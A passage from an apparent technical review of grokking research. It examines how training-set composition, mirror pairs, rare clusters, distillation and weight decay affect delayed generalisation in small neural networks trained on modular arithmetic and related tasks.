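Tian and colleagues conclude that a training set must carry enough effective information, which depends on how much one example reveals about another. This describes the requirement more accurately than a minimum number of pairs, but the number of distinct sums does not fully explain the results. Manir and Rupa's transformers generalised from a random 20% of the table, which contained only about 36% of the distinct sums. Differences in network or training length may account for this, or mirror pairs may matter in another way.

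Tian and colleagues also propose a broader theory. They define a low-loss region as the set of weights whose loss on given examples is below some threshold. They argue that generalisation comes late when the regions for the training and test sets overlap only partly and the network takes a long time to reach the overlap. The network and the examples determine the regions, while λ and η affect how the weights move through them. But weights that solve the whole table lie in both regions under any split, so the regions overlapped even in the runs that failed. The theory does not yet explain how the split made the overlap harder to reach, as it must have done in those runs.

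Some networks treat both input orders alike by design. In *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026), the network first adds the two input embeddings, so (a, b) and (b, a) always give the same output. If a network of this kind memorises a random 30% of the table, it immediately answers about 30% of the test pairs correctly. Counting both orders as one example, as Liu and colleagues did, avoids this.

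Gu, Chen and colleagues found that, for i² + ij + j² modulo 97, raising the training fraction from 50% to 60% and 70% hardly changed the number of correct answers on test pairs. They attribute this to the irregular arrangement of pairs with equal answers, but mirror pairs might also explain it. A network that had learned only that order doesn't matter would answer a test pair correctly whenever the training set contained its mirror image. At training fraction α, that is true of a share α(1 − α) of the whole table, or 25%, 24% and 21% at the three fractions, which is also nearly constant. Measuring accuracy separately for test pairs with and without a mirror image in training would show which explanation is right.

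### Rare and missing kinds of example

Distance has a clearer meaning when the inputs are points in space rather than arbitrary symbols. In *Grokking Explained*, Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) generated points in 117 dimensions and divided them into four classes of two clusters each, with all eight cluster centres the same distance apart. Test accuracy plateaued when the training set left out a cluster, but the network generalised late when the training set kept even 1% as many examples of that cluster as of the others.

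In a training set of 4,000 points with one rare cluster in each class, 1% means about ten examples of each rare cluster and 990 of each common one. Ten examples barely affect the training loss once the network fits them, but they show which class the cluster belongs to. Without any examples, the network cannot learn this at any value of λ, because the missing cluster is as far from the other cluster in its own class as from those in the other classes.

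The result was different when each class had ten clusters that were closer to one another than to the clusters of other classes. Networks learned, sometimes late in training, to classify clusters that had no examples in the training set. This supports the idea behind Theorem 3.10, that nearby examples can substitute for missing ones, in a setting where the inputs themselves determine which examples are near.

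Carvalho and colleagues argue that a mismatch between training and test data is the main cause of delayed generalisation, and that strong regularisation only amplifies it. Their experiments show that such a mismatch can produce a delay, but not how important weight decay is by comparison, because every reported run used λ = 0.0001 and starting weights eight times the usual size, a scale that can cause a delay by itself.

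Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) avoid this difficulty in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* by using a model without weight decay. It classifies x by the sign of the score w · x + b, and the best boundary passes through the origin. The loss falls exponentially as the scores grow, so training continues to enlarge w after the model has fitted every example. The model's boundary lies |b|/‖w‖ from the origin, and the model generalises fully only when this distance is close to zero.

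At first, every training example influences b. Later, only the examples closest to the boundary have much effect, and b moves towards

½ ln(A₊/A₋),

where A₊ and A₋ measure the total influence of those examples in each class. If one class has many more of them, b moves away from zero even if the two classes are equally large overall. The boundary shifts, and the model misclassifies some new examples while still fitting the training set.

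The boundary eventually returns because w keeps growing while b levels off, but ‖w‖ grows only in proportion to ln t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from 100 to 10,000. The balance of examples near the boundary causes this delay without any weight decay. However, the model is a simple linear classifier, and the result does not carry over directly to modular addition.

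### Learning from another network

A network can also learn from fewer pairs if each pair comes with more information. *When Data Falls Short* tested this through distillation, in which a student network learns to match the output probabilities of a trained teacher network. The teacher gives a probability for every possible answer, whereas an ordinary label gives only the correct one. The teacher learned addition or subtraction modulo 113 from 35% of the pairs, and the student learned the same operation modulo 107.

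With 20% of the pairs, ordinary training failed both without decay and with AdamW at λ = 1. With distillation, the second network generalised quickly in both cases, though decay improved its final accuracy. Any critical training set size therefore depends on the information each example provides as well as the number of examples.

The paper describes generalisation from so few pairs as impossible without distillation, but its runs ended after 30,000 iterations. Manir and Rupa's transformers, also trained at λ = 1 with 20% of the pairs, took between 32,000 and 80,000 steps to generalise. The runs without distillation may therefore have ended too early. Distillation clearly speeds up learning, but this experiment does not show that the task is unlearnable without it.

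Starting from a trained network also helped. A network that had learned the operation modulo 113 generalised without the usual long delay when it continued training on ordinary examples modulo 107, but it quickly forgot the original task.

### Changing decay and the training set together

Most studies vary either λ or the training set. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks* used the same split at every λ so that only the training dynamics would differ, and *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* used one split for each of its grids. Gu, Chen and colleagues instead kept λ at 1 and changed the excluded area. A brief search found no experiment that varies both λ and the arrangement of pairs in the addition table.

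Without such an experiment, we do not know whether a different λ would have helped the networks with excluded squares. Varma and colleagues' argument suggests it would not, because λ cancels when they compare the norms of two solutions. But in the noise model, the upper decay threshold rises with the amount of data, so a λ that works for a full random sample could be too strong for a less informative one. Repeating the square experiment at several values of λ, with random training sets of the same size as controls, would help decide between these possibilities.

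One experiment in the 12,000-parameter study varied both λ and how 160 training examples were used. The task was ab + cd modulo 10. One setup used a single network trained on 160 complete problems, which is 1.6% of the possible inputs. The other combined the answers of two networks, one for multiplication and one for addition. Each was trained on 80 examples, or 80% of the pairs for its operation.

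| λ | Single network | Single network shown the intermediate steps | Two combined networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 0.1 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The numbers are counts of runs that reached 70% accuracy on unseen problems. Stronger decay helped considerably when the training examples covered most of a small task, but hardly at all when they covered little of a large one. The combined networks also learned simpler tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of arrangement. They did not always learn the rules. In one run, they scored 97% on problems whose final addition was in the training set and 10% on the others.

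Chou and Hoang (2026) come closer to separating the two factors in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, though on a different task. They trained transformers to classify the sum of five numbers as odd or even. A shortcut, checking only whether the largest number was odd or even, gave the right answer for a chosen share r of the training examples. The training set always contained 16,384 examples, so changing r altered its make-up but not its size. They counted a network as generalising only if it classified every example correctly in a test set where the shortcut always failed.

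At λ = 0.1, a more reliable shortcut (higher r) helped two-layer, two-head networks learn the true rule. None of 30 generalised at r = 0.5, while 13 did at r = 0.7 and 23 at r = 0.9. Chou and Hoang suggest that the network quickly fits the examples where the shortcut works, so the gradients from those examples become small and the exceptions dominate training. Networks with one layer and one head showed the opposite pattern, with ten generalising at r = 0.5 and none at r = 0.9.

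Raising λ to 0.4 hardly changed how many of the two-layer networks found the rule at r = 0.9. Of the 30 networks, 21 found it at some point, but 15 of those later lost it. On this task, the make-up of the training set strongly affected whether a network found the rule, and stronger decay made the rule difficult to keep.
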